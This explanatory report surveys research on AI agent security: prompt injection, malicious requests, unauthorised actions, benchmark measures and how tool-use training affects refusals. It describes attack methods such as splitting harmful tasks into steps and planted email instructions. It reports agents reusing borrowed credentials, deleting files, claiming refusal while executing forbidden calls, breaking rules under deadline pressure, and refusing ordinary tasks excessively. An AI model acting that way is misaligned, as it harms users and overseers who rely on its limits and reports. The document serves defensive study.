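# Adversarial training of AI agents against security abuse, and the limits of general safety training

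## Agents, security abuse and ordinary safety training

An AI agent is a language model that works with surrounding software to pursue a task by calling tools and reading the results. These tools might search the web, run code, query a database or send email. A chatbot's bad output does damage only if someone acts on it, whereas an agent can send the email or move the money itself. Developers have therefore begun to add adversarial training, which trains agents on examples of attacks and other abuse, to the safety training that chat models already receive. How well either kind of training protects against abuse depends first on how an agent works.

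### The agent loop

The word "agent" has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Its working description is a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. Unlike a plain model, which answers a query in one pass, an agent acts, looks at the result and acts again. *ReAct* (2022) describes an early form of this loop, in which the model alternates between written reasoning, which changes nothing in the outside world, and actions, whose results it then reads. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides a full cycle into eight stages, from parsing the request to reflecting on the outcome, though simple tool-calling agents skip planning and reflection.

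He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write the loop down compactly. The agent starts with a system prompt *s*, which holds its standing instructions, and a user's task *u*. Its first action *a*₁ consists of some text and, usually, one or more tool calls. The tools run and return an observation *o*₁. The model then chooses *a*₂ with *s*, *u*, *a*₁ and *o*₁ all in view, and so on until it produces an action without a tool call, which ends the run. The full record is the trajectory:

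τ = (*s*, *u*, *a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂, *o*₂, …, *a*ₙ)

A user might ask an email assistant to summarize the morning's mail and reply to a supplier. The assistant's trajectory would contain the request, the call that lists the inbox, the text of every message it opened, the reply it sent and the closing summary. The supplier's words appear in the same stream of text as the user's, and a language model has no formal way to tell instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo*. A harmful act can also appear in a tool call midway through the trajectory, while the closing summary looks normal.

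### Ordinary safety training

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large collection of documents. They then shape its behaviour in further stages, often three.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with responses, making each token (a word or piece of a word) of the given response more probable. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the aim as teaching the model to follow instructions and produce well-formed answers. The response can be an essay, a refusal or a tool call, but the model learns only from responses that a person or another model has already written.

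Preference optimisation uses two responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used version, trains on the pairs without a separate model to score responses. Training on the contrast between two responses can improve a model even when imitating the better one no longer does. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of openly documented language models, reports that further fine-tuning on answers from another model, Qwen3 32B, made the Olmo model worse. The model improved when such answers were paired with much poorer ones from a tiny model for preference optimisation.

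In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and a scoring rule rewards the outcome. For a mathematics problem, Olmo 3's rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For open-ended chat, a second language model gives a score between 0 and 1. The model tries each prompt several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Developers write the scoring rule instead of ideal responses, and the model learns whatever scores well under that rule.

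General safety training uses examples, mostly conversations, to teach a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Most developers do it with fine-tuning and preference optimisation after the initial training, according to *Safety Mid-Training* (2026). Models usually learn to refuse in the written answer, according to *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026). In the training data for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, for example, safety accounts for about 90,000 of 2.27 million fine-tuning prompts (4%) and about 11,900 of 200,000 preference prompts (6%). The reinforcement-learning set of about 105,000 prompts covers mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, but has no safety category.

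Training as a whole nonetheless changes behaviour a great deal. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports tests of twelve saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time before any of the three stages, compared with 3.9% for the finished instruction-following version and 7.6% for the finished reasoning version. However, preference optimisation raised the unsafe rate in both versions, and reinforcement learning then lowered it, though not to the level the instruction-following version had reached after fine-tuning alone. By contrast, on the Olmo developers' own safety score, where higher is better, the reasoning model improved slightly during preference optimisation, from 65.8 to 67.7.

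These figures concern text answers, and until recently most of the training did too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment data was ordinary chat with no tool use, and nearly all its reinforcement-learning environments for harmlessness were also chats without tool calls. According to the paper, this had been enough while people used the models mainly for conversation. Anthropic has since added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to those environments.

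### Three ways to abuse an email assistant

Security abuse means using an agent's access for an unauthorised or harmful purpose. It takes three forms. An email assistant that can read the user's inbox, open files in their drive and send mail can illustrate all three.

A *malicious request* is a harmful task that comes from the agent's own user. For example, a user might ask the assistant to email forty pensioners in the name of their bank and collect their card numbers. The assistant should refuse, and it has no legitimate task left to finish. The refusal has to cover its actions as well as its words, since an assistant that apologizes but still sends the emails has not refused.

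In an *indirect prompt injection*, a third party plants an instruction in material that the agent reads while working for an innocent user. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarize the morning's mail, and one message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward her folder of contracts to an outside address. The assistant should not follow the instruction. It should finish the summary and preferably tell the user about the odd message.

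Attacks of this type worked on commercial products early on. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, got two web agents, Anthropic's Computer Use and MultiOn, to send phishing emails to a user's contacts from the user's own account. In another test, posts on Reddit directed an agent to a fraudulent shop, and the agent handed over card numbers and addresses in all ten trials. When the researchers gave it the shop's web address directly, it did so in none of ten trials. Those agents are old now, but the test showed that the same trap could succeed or fail depending on how the agent reached it.

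An *unauthorised action* is a step beyond what the user or operator permitted, which the agent takes without an attacker or anyone else directing it to. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the quarterly report to a company-wide list, and the mail server rejects the message because her account has no right to post there. While searching the drive, the assistant finds an administrator's password in a shared note, logs in with it and sends the report. Preparing the report and first trying to send it were fine, but after the rejection the assistant should have told the user and asked what to do instead of using the password.

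What an agent is permitted to do is harder to determine than the example suggests. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) defines an overeager action as one that the user's prompt neither explicitly nor implicitly authorises, and that changes something or reads a sensitive location. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what a prompt implicitly authorises. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user casually asked for a directory to be tidied, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted all five files, including the only copy of a set of production credentials.

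*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a case similar to the borrowed password. A coding agent whose access token has expired finds a colleague's token in a file marked "do not share" and uses it to meet a deadline. Under the paper's scoring guide, this is severe misuse because "nothing authorized it; the deadline is not authorization". Installing a colleague's credential also counts as misuse, even if the agent then deletes it and reports the problem. If an agent searches the credential stores but finds nobody else's credential, the guide does not count this particular fault, though the search may still be objectionable.

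The correct response to one case fails in the others. If the assistant stops working when it meets the planted instruction, the innocent user doesn't get her summary, and any stranger can stop her work by sending her an email. In the fraud case, the harmful instruction is the whole task, so the assistant can't set it aside and continue without committing the fraud. In the case of the administrator's password, there is no planted instruction to ignore. The assistant has to notice that its own next step would exceed its permission, even though the user's request is legitimate.

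Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, explain the difference in terms of authorisation. The planted instruction fails on *source authorisation* because its author has no authority to command the agent. The fraud fails on *task alignment* because the user may give the agent orders, but the agent may not pursue this objective. The borrowed password fails chiefly on *action alignment* because the objective is sound, but one step goes beyond what it permits. They add a fourth condition, *data isolation*, under which information must not cross from one user, session or privilege level to another without permission. An agent that picks up a credential in one setting and uses it in another can breach this condition too.

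Their main claim is that the content of an action is not enough to determine whether it is a violation. For each of the 45 attacker goals in two injection test suites, AgentDojo and WASP, one of them constructed a situation in which a real user might ask for the same thing. Forwarding a login code to an outsider can be theft, but a user might also want to share the code with a trusted partner. How plausible each situation is remains a matter of judgement, and one person made all the judgements, but the claim requires only that such situations exist. It applies less to malicious requests, since helping to rob pensioners, for example, is wrong whoever asks. General safety training teaches a model to recognise and decline harmful requests, so it fits that form of abuse best.

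The Frontier Model Forum's brief of June 2026 uses the term "agent security" for agents in benign deployment, covering attacks on them and accidental harm when they act against their users' intentions. It treats malicious actors who use agents for cyberattacks as a separate problem. In this report, security abuse includes all three. A developer usually trains one model for all of these cases, so training against criminal use can change how the model treats an innocent user whose inbox contains a stranger's instruction.

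### Measuring security and usefulness together

Researchers who test agents against injection rely mainly on three measures, which Debenedetti and colleagues defined for AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments with 97 ordinary tasks. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 attacked cases. After each run, code inspects the state of the environment, such as the list of sent emails, to see which tasks the agent carried out. This is harder to set up than a language model judge, but an injection that fools the agent might also fool such a judge.

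*Benign utility* is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when no attack is present. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's task, and *utility under attack* is the share in which it carries out the user's task.

Suppose three versions of the email assistant each attempt the same ten tasks twice, once with a clean inbox and once with a planted instruction in it. The numbers are invented.

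| Version of the assistant | Benign utility | Attack success rate | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Stops at every suspicious message | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Usually ignores planted instructions | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Of the three assistants, the one that stops at every suspicious message is the best on attack success alone. But an attacker can make it useless by sending the user suspicious emails. Only the last column shows this fault, because benign utility is measured with a clean inbox, which gives the assistant no reason to stop.

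The untrained assistant completed the user's task in 7 of 10 runs, but six attacks also succeeded, so in at least three runs the user got her summary and the attacker got the contracts. Debenedetti et al. count a run only if the agent finishes the user's task without adversarial side effects, whereas He et al. count every run in which the user's task succeeds. The first rule would lower the assistant's score to 4 out of 10 at most. Scores for utility under attack from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

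A low attack success rate can also come from inaction or incompetence. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in AgentDojo trials under its default prompt, but the model had often put off financial actions because the request left details unspecified. The experimenters switched to a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of the time tended to be easier to attack, plausibly because the weaker ones accepted the attacker's task and then failed at it.

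All three measures suit injection better than the other kinds of abuse. A malicious request contains no innocent task to complete, so utility under attack does not apply. Attack success can't be counted for unauthorised actions, because they involve no attacker.

### Static and adaptive attacks

An attack success rate depends on the attack as much as on the agent. A *static attack* is a text written in advance that stays the same however the agent responds. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker revises the text based on how the defended agent responds. For example, the stranger who wants the contracts might first bluntly order the agent to forward them. If nothing arrives, he can send another message that presents the transfer as a routine step in the company's archiving procedure, and keep trying.

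He and colleagues point out that "adaptive" has two meanings in the literature. Machine-learning researchers tend to use it for an attacker who knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it, while security researchers tend to use it for one who queries the system repeatedly and learns from each result. A real attacker may do both. The strongest automated searches run the agent hundreds of times on a single task.

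When they built AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues noted that static tests call for caution because it is extremely easy to make a defence that stops any particular attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) gives a recent example. DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a frontier model, resists the benchmark's static attack fairly well by itself, with the attack succeeding in under 10% of cases. Adding PIGuard, a filter that screens incoming text for injections, lowered that rate to 0.0% but also cut benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. Adaptive attacks then succeeded against the filtered agent in 8.2% of cases, a higher rate than the static attack had achieved against the agent without a filter.

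## Whether refusals learned in conversation carry over to actions

One might expect a model that refuses to write a fraudulent email in a chat to refuse to send one as an agent. Since 2024 several groups of researchers have argued that this expectation is mistaken, and that agents need safety training of their own. Their argument has four premises:

1. Most safety examples are conversations, and the harm in them lies in the text of the answer.
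2. A model trained on such examples learns to refuse inputs that resemble them, and does not learn to judge harm in general.
3. Agent work presents the same harm in other forms: as tool calls, in long contexts, as partial steps that look innocent, and under pressure to finish.
4. Training a model to use tools weakens its refusals further.

The argument applies mainly to malicious requests, which the agent should refuse. Indirect prompt injection calls for a different response, so even perfect refusals would not solve it.

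Anthropic reports that the safety data for Claude 4 included hardly any tool use, which confirms, for that family of models, the premise that safety training consists mostly of conversations. For most of the other commercial models discussed below, researchers can only infer what the safety data contained from how the models behave.

### The same request in a chat and in a browser

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*. They wrote 100 harmful tasks for browser agents and matched each with a chat request for the same harm. In one pair, the chatbot has to write an email persuading someone to share their social security number, and the agent has to write such an email to a named recipient. The harm is text that the agent posts or sends in 47 of the tasks, and a series of actions, such as guessing the password to a private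 account, in the other 53. An attack counted as successful if the model attempted the harm, even if it failed. GPT-4o judged most runs, and for ten tasks a program counted actions such as repeated logins.

The researchers first made each request plainly, without a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusals). GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent. The researchers then had people rewrite the requests that each agent had refused.

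| Model behind the browser agent | Attempted when asked plainly | Attempted after human rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 98% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67% | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% | 65% |
| o1-mini | 24% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 70% |
| o1-preview | 13% | 63% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 11% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10% | 73% |

The alarming figures in the middle column come from two OpenAI models. Refusal rates fell least between chat and browser for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1, so refusals learned by 2024 could carry over fairly well in some models. The rewritten requests worked on every agent, but the table has no chat figures for the same rewrites, so they may have exposed a general weakness to clever wording rather than one specific to agents.

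Kumar and colleagues ran two further tests to narrow down the cause. In one, they placed a Wikipedia page of nearly 25,000 tokens before each chat request. In the other, they gave the chat models imitation tools for sending email and posting online. The long page raised the attack success rate only for Gemini, and models with tools refused about as reliably as models without them. The researchers infer that developers had already included some function calls in safety training, so the premise that this training covers only conversations is not wholly true even of 2024 models. They suspect that the models lacked safety training in full agent settings, which combine long contexts with tool calls, but they did not train a model to test this.

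A second set of web tasks, *SAFEARENA* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025), has 250 harmful tasks on four imitation websites, including a forum and a shop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 64.0% of them, GPT-4o 31.4%, and Qwen-2-VL-72B only 0.7%. The researchers conclude that safety training transfers poorly to web tasks. This is similar to the result from the first set, but the evidence is weaker because the main comparison is between harmful and harmless web tasks, without a chat version of either. A model that refuses almost nothing on the web might refuse little in chat as well.

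Their design does deal with another problem, that an incompetent agent can look safe. Tur and colleagues paired each harmful task with a harmless one that needs the same skills, such as sending the shop owner a thank-you note instead of a blackmail demand. Their normalized safety score uses only the pairs whose harmless task the agent can do:

score = 1 − (pairs with both tasks completed ÷ pairs with the harmless task completed)

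Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55.0%, GPT-4o 31.7% and Qwen-2-VL-72B 21.5%. Raw completion rates are less dependable. GPT-4o completed 34.7% of harmful tasks according to the paper's abstract but 22.8% according to its conclusion, apparently because a language model judged the runs in one case and a program checked the websites in the other.

### Refusing in words while acting

All these models are from 2024, and so is AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious requests with simulated tools. It contains 110 harmful behaviours expanded into 440 tasks, according to Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSAFETY*. Its developers found models "surprisingly compliant", and they scored refusals and completed harm separately on the same runs. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, point out that separate scores don't show how often a model refuses and completes the harm in the same run. If a model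 refuses in 40% of runs and completes the harm in 50%, it could be doing both in anywhere from 0% to 40% of runs.

Kumar and colleagues had already seen such cases. When asked to find a tutorial on smuggling cash out of the United States, a GPT-4o agent filled in the search box, wrote two refusals and then went to click the search button. Cartagena and Teixeira set out to count such cases in six newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They built simulated workplaces in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law, each with four or five tools that hold sensitive records. Each field had seven harmful scenarios, five with a jailbreak, such as a false identity, and two with a direct request. In half the runs the user named the tool to call, and in the rest the user only described a goal, such as gathering everything on the patients in a drug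 trial.

All six models had runs in which they refused in the final message but carried out the forbidden action through tool calls. In one run, the model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols, but it queried the patient records and exported a document. Even with a system prompt that told the model to check its authorisation before every call and to explain itself instead of violating privacy rules, the researchers counted 219 such runs. They had planned about 4,500 harmful runs with this prompt, so the rate is roughly 5% if the count covers all of them.

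In four of the six fields, this measure does not distinguish a model that opens a sensitive file, sees that it should not have, and declines to pass anything on from one that exports the file and denies it. Any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counts as forbidden in those fields, and the researchers judged the text of the last message, after all tool calls had ended. In a third of the runs, a monitoring program blocked forbidden calls and returned a denial, so a model that then told the user it could not continue may have been counted as refusing.

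Late refusals are common enough to matter. Human reviewers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs on SafeArena's human-written tasks found that it refused immediately in 18.8% of cases and after starting work in 45.1%. The delay does no harm if the agent has only opened a forum page, but if it has already read a patient's records, some of the harm is done.

Whatever the right rate is, a refusal in the text is poor evidence that the tool calls were safe. The effect of the system prompt is clearer. The share of runs without a forbidden call differed by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model, between a prompt that urged caution and one that urged the model to call tools proactively. The models could evidently decline such calls, but whether they did depended heavily on a few sentences of framing. This fits the premise that models learn to refuse certain kinds of input. It also suggests that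 the unwanted behaviour depends partly on what the operator writes, not only on training.

### Which parts of agent work weaken refusal

A deep-research agent plans a line of inquiry, searches the web and writes a long report. In *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the open model QwQ-32B on 313 harmful questions, first on its own and then as the model running a research agent called WebThinker. When asked which symptoms to mention to a doctor to get amphetamines, the model on its own refused and gave a safety warning, while the agent wrote a report with the symptoms, clinical settings and drug names. Across all 313 questions, the share of answers that contained none of the refusal phrases on a set list rose from 7% for the model on its own to 49% for the agent.

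The researchers acknowledge that this comparison changes several things at once: access to the web, the length of the context, the role the prompt assigns to the model, and the division of the work into steps. They then introduced these changes one after another and had a language model judge whether each answer was a refusal.

| Set-up with QwQ-32B | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 7% |
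| With a role prompt | 16% |
| With a role prompt and web access | 19% |
| With a role prompt, web access and long examples | 23% |
| Full WebThinker agent | 42% |

The largest increase, 19 points, came with the full multi-step process. Removing web search from the full agent made its reports less detailed but barely changed the attack success rate. These results agree with Kumar and colleagues' finding that long contexts and tools have little effect by themselves.

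Chen and colleagues also tested the agent's roles separately. Harmful questions asked directly succeeded 9.9% of the time. Telling the model that it was a planner, web explorer or article editor raised this to between 13% and 22%. Giving each role a concrete task derived from the harmful question raised it to between 51% and 76%. The last increase is hard to interpret because some of those tasks may be harmless on their own. For example, a web explorer has no reason to refuse to look up the symptoms of attention deficit disorder.

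The results are also uncertain because they depend on how attack success is measured. On one set of medical questions, the agent built on Qwen3-32B had an attack success rate of 81% when success meant the absence of refusal phrases, but 5% when the language model judged success. The deep-research results point in the same direction across most models and question sets, but no single percentage deserves much weight.

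#### Harm that the model registers without refusing

To find an explanation, the same researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to detect signs of refusal and harmful content. When the agent reached its writing stage, the harm probe classified the collected material as harmful, but the refusal probe still indicated compliance. The premise that a model "does not learn to judge harm in general" may therefore be slightly wrong, since the model's internal state can carry information about harm that does not lead to a refusal in this setting.

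A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Chen and colleagues also subtracted the direction that their probe associated with refusal from the agent's internal activity. The attack success rate rose from 8% to 32%. This is good evidence that the direction affects refusal, but weaker evidence that role prompts work by suppressing it, which the experiment did not test. The 8% figure is puzzling because the paper reports 42% elsewhere for the same model, agent and questions.

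The researchers also used the harm probe as a defence. A monitor read the model's activity at each stage and stopped the run after six warnings, which cut the attack success rate on the original questions from 42% to 5%. They warn that such an aggressive rule may also stop harmless research.

The gap was much smaller with GPT-5.4, the newest model in any of these experiments. The model refused every question in plain chat and complied with 10% as a research agent. When the researchers reworded the questions as academic inquiries, the agent complied with 51%, but they give no figure for the reworded questions in plain chat. Their separate score for harmful detail also rose less between chat and agent for GPT-5.4 (from 1.69 to 1.99) than for QwQ-32B (from 0.01 to 2.31). GPT-5.4 scored 1.69 in chat even though it was recorded as refusing every question, which suggests that the two measures define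 refusal differently.

#### Partial steps and long conversations

Users can split up a harmful task themselves. Tur and colleagues had a person give an agent 49 tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had refused, breaking each into small steps such as opening the forum, clicking the button for a new post and typing the given text. The agent carried out all 49, and the person needed an average of 1.26 attempts per task. In deep research, the agent's own software divides up the work, so a user can get some of the same effect without deliberately splitting the task.

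Harm spread across many steps is a harder problem than unfamiliar input. Each step may be one the agent should usually perform, and a model that refused every step that could be part of a crime would be useless. The agent has to judge the trajectory as a whole, and evidence of harm may appear only near the end.

Longer contexts seem to make agents more vulnerable to attack when they consist of real work. Wei and colleagues tested five models as personal assistants with files, email and web access in simulated workplaces. On eight financial scenarios, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 50.0% of the time in conversations of 10 turns and 77.5% in conversations of 64 turns. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 75.0% and 95.0%. The attacks were indirect prompt injections, so these results do not measure refusal of malicious requests. Kumar and colleagues found that placing a Wikipedia page before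 a request had little effect on most of the models they tested, but the longer conversations in Wei and colleagues' tests included colleagues, routines and a task in progress. Wei and colleagues think this richer context makes the agent more willing to follow instructions in sources it has come to trust.

According to the paper's conclusion, models that refuse harmful chat requests comply with 40% to 75% of the injected attacks. This compares malicious requests with indirect prompt injection, and a model could be excellent at refusing the first and bad at resisting the second even if its refusals carried over from conversation to actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded a credential or carried out a destructive action in these tests, although other attacks on it often worked.

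#### Pressure to finish

An agent can also break a rule because the rule blocks its goal. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave agents legitimate tasks and rules that made those tasks difficult or impossible. In one task, a traveller had to reach Tokyo by nine in the morning, and a firm rule forbade air travel. The agent searched the railway timetables, found that the fastest train arrived five hours late, retried, and then decided to book a flight as an exception. When the task was worded without urgency, the agent again found no permitted route, but it told the user so.

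Their main measure is the share of applicable rules that the agent follows at each step, averaged over the run. Under high pressure, it fell from 0.711 to 0.545 for GPT-4o and from 0.692 to 0.468 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Repeating the rules prominently in the instructions did not help GPT-4o under pressure (0.511), and neither did asking it to criticize its own plan first (0.529). The researchers also tried shielding the agent's planning component from urgent messages and failed attempts. This raised Gemini's score under pressure from 0.468 to 0.558, but GPT-4o's only from 0.545 to 0.561.

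Jiang and Tang argue that capable models strategically give up safety to get more done. GPT-4o's results fit this, since it reached its goal more often under pressure (0.690 against 0.609). Gemini 2.5 Pro broke more rules under pressure and also reached its goal less often (0.585 against 0.663), which looks more like general deterioration than trading safety for success. GPT-4o also failed more than a quarter of the rule checks under low pressure, so part of the problem is that agents lose track of rules.

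The breaches here are unauthorised actions, not failures to refuse a malicious user. They bear on refusal because some tasks had no permissible solution, so the agent should have declined them. Learning to recognise harmful requests does not help an agent when the request itself is harmless, such as one for a trip to Tokyo.

### What training for tool use does to refusals

Developers turn a chat model into a better agent by training it on successful runs. These rarely contain anything to refuse, so the model mostly sees examples in which the right response to an instruction is to start work. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by giving models harmful tasks before and after fine-tuning them on harmless tasks of the same type. They fine-tuned three small open models on web navigation and, separately, on coding. They also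 fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the coding tasks through their developers' services.

| Model | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks refused | Harmful code tasks completed | Harmful code tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
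| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | not tested | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | not tested | not tested | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after the training, but the training also made the models more competent, so the increase alone does not show that it eroded refusal. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B completed 9 of the 63 harmful web tasks, refused 2, and did neither on the other 52. Afterwards it completed 36 and refused 8. It had become more dangerous even though it refused more often, because it could now carry out more of the tasks. GLM-4's web refusals also rose slightly.

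The refusal columns are better evidence than the completion columns, because greater skill alone does not explain why a model stops refusing a task. Refusals of harmful code tasks fell in all five models, and Llama's refusals of harmful web tasks fell from 20 to 5. But most of these models refused few tasks to begin with, and the refusal rate of GPT-4o-mini, which refused most, fell by only three percentage points. The experiments support the premise for several small models but do not show how far refusals would fall in a well-defended one.

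Hahm and colleagues traced part of the change to how the model begins its answers. A language model writes one token at a time, and its opening words influence the rest. Before the web training, all of Llama's refusals of harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". After it, the model gave much higher probability to openings that start the task. When the researchers forced the fine-tuned agent to begin every answer with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success rate on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

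Their remedy, Prefix Injection Guard, looks for an opening that does less damage. The procedure works as follows:

1. A capable language model proposes five possible openings.
2. The agent tries each one on a few harmful and harmless tasks, and the opening earns a score for harmful tasks refused plus a score for harmless tasks completed.
3. The best openings so far go back to the language model as examples for its next proposals.
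4. After 20 rounds, the developer keeps the opening with the highest total and places it before the agent's responses.

On average, the guard text raised refusals of harmful tasks by 68.3 percentage points on the web and 44.6 in code, and lowered success on harmless tasks by 1.8 points. The researchers could not insert the text at the start of the two commercial models' answers, so they added it to the end of the user's prompt instead. Even with the guard, the Llama coding agent refused only 35.6% of harmful tasks.

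Steering the first few words of the agent's response restored many of the lost refusals without changing the model's weights. Probes on the fine-tuned agents also still responded to phrases such as "hacking tools", although Hahm and colleagues caution that they had to train the probes on chat data. Both results suggest that fine-tuning suppressed the refusals learned earlier without erasing them. Even if tool-use training does weaken refusals, developers may not need safety training on agent tasks to recover a good part of them, since steering the first few words might be enough.

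### Safety training that survived

By contrast, an experiment with preference optimisation suggests that safety training may persist through later training for helpfulness. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. For instance, a user with a full disk asks the agent to delete as many files as possible, or a clinician asks for a larger dose of a drug without saying how much. Another language model scores each run separately for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3.

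Plaut expected to find, as Hahm and colleagues had, that initially safe models lose their caution when trained to be helpful. He could not test this at first because all 19 open-weight models he tried already scored poorly on safety. They typically acted at the first opportunity, without gathering the information they needed to decide what to do. Most of these requests call for care rather than refusal, and refusing to send a fire engine to a burning house, for example, would be one of the least safe responses. Refusals learned in chat therefore could not have prevented this behavior, however well they carried over.

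He therefore trained four of the models for safety himself. He collected 3,888 runs from 27 models, paired good runs with bad runs on the same task, and applied direct preference optimisation. Half the tasks served for training and the other half for testing. A different language model judged the tests from the one that had scored the training data, so that the agents could not profit from learning one judge's quirks. He then trained the safer models a second time, now for helpfulness alone, and measured how much of the gain remained:

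persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) ÷ (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

Plaut found that models trained for both helpfulness and safety kept, on average, 84% of the difference in safety score between a model trained only for helpfulness and one trained only for safety. For example, if those two models scored 1.0 and 2.0 (invented numbers), the model trained for both would score 1.84.

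The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Hahm and colleagues' models had learned safety from their developers, probably mostly in conversation, and were then given new kinds of tasks. Plaut's models learned both safety and helpfulness on tasks from the same collection. His method also discourages large changes from the starting model, which in the second stage was the safe model. His helpfulness data did not work against safety, because its safety and helpfulness scores were almost unrelated, whereas every example in Hahm and colleagues' data rewarded carrying out the task.

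Plaut presents the result as a new line of inquiry, not as a contradiction of earlier work. The paper's original title lacked the word "May". The result lends some support to the conclusion of the four-premise argument, because safety training on agent tasks produced a large change in behaviour that the developers' own training had not. But the change lasted through a round of further training, which is evidence against the premise about erosion.

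Across all the training schemes, safer models were less helpful, and the relation was close to a straight line (*R*² = 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect line). Training for both qualities at once produced the same tradeoff. Some runs in the data did score well on both. In those runs, the agent simply looked up what it needed and then offered the user clear options before acting, but none of the trained models learned to do this reliably.

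## Why refusal is the wrong response to a hijacked task

An agent that refuses a task because of an indirect prompt injection fails a user who did nothing wrong. As He and colleagues point out, the agent has to ignore the planted instruction and still finish the task using the material around it, which is often in the same message.

An agent that encounters an injection should do whatever it would have done without the planted text. The training data therefore needs a different target response for each task, whereas much the same short refusal is correct for thousands of different malicious requests. Developers can still generate these target responses automatically by running the model on a clean copy of the same material.

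Refusal training also teaches the model to look for harmful content, but a planted instruction may contain none. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write injections for web pages, and one that succeeded was a polite request to include a link to a certain website. In a test from *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026), a user wanted details of earbuds, but a product description told the agent to search for graphics cards. Both instructions would be fine coming from the user, but here they lack the source authorisation that Siu and colleagues describe.

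Refusing too readily makes an agent less useful even when nobody is attacking. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports results on AgentDyn, which includes 60 ordinary tasks where the agent has to change its plans according to what it reads. Anthropic's Opus 5 completed 70.0% of them and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%, a difference of only eight tasks. The researchers inspected the runs and attribute much of Opus 5's shortfall to excessive refusals.

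### Instructions and data in one stream

Markers in the single stream of text that a model reads give each part a role, such as system, user or tool, but these roles only weakly separate instructions from data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that putting the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message did not reliably separate them. Neither did better prompts or fine-tuning, at least without making the models less useful.

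*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers the explanation that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained probes on the model's internal activity, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening. The probes gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, and 83% when all the markers were removed. The wording overrode the label even when the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's words. The probability of reasoning was again 85%, and the probability that the passage came from the user was 2%.

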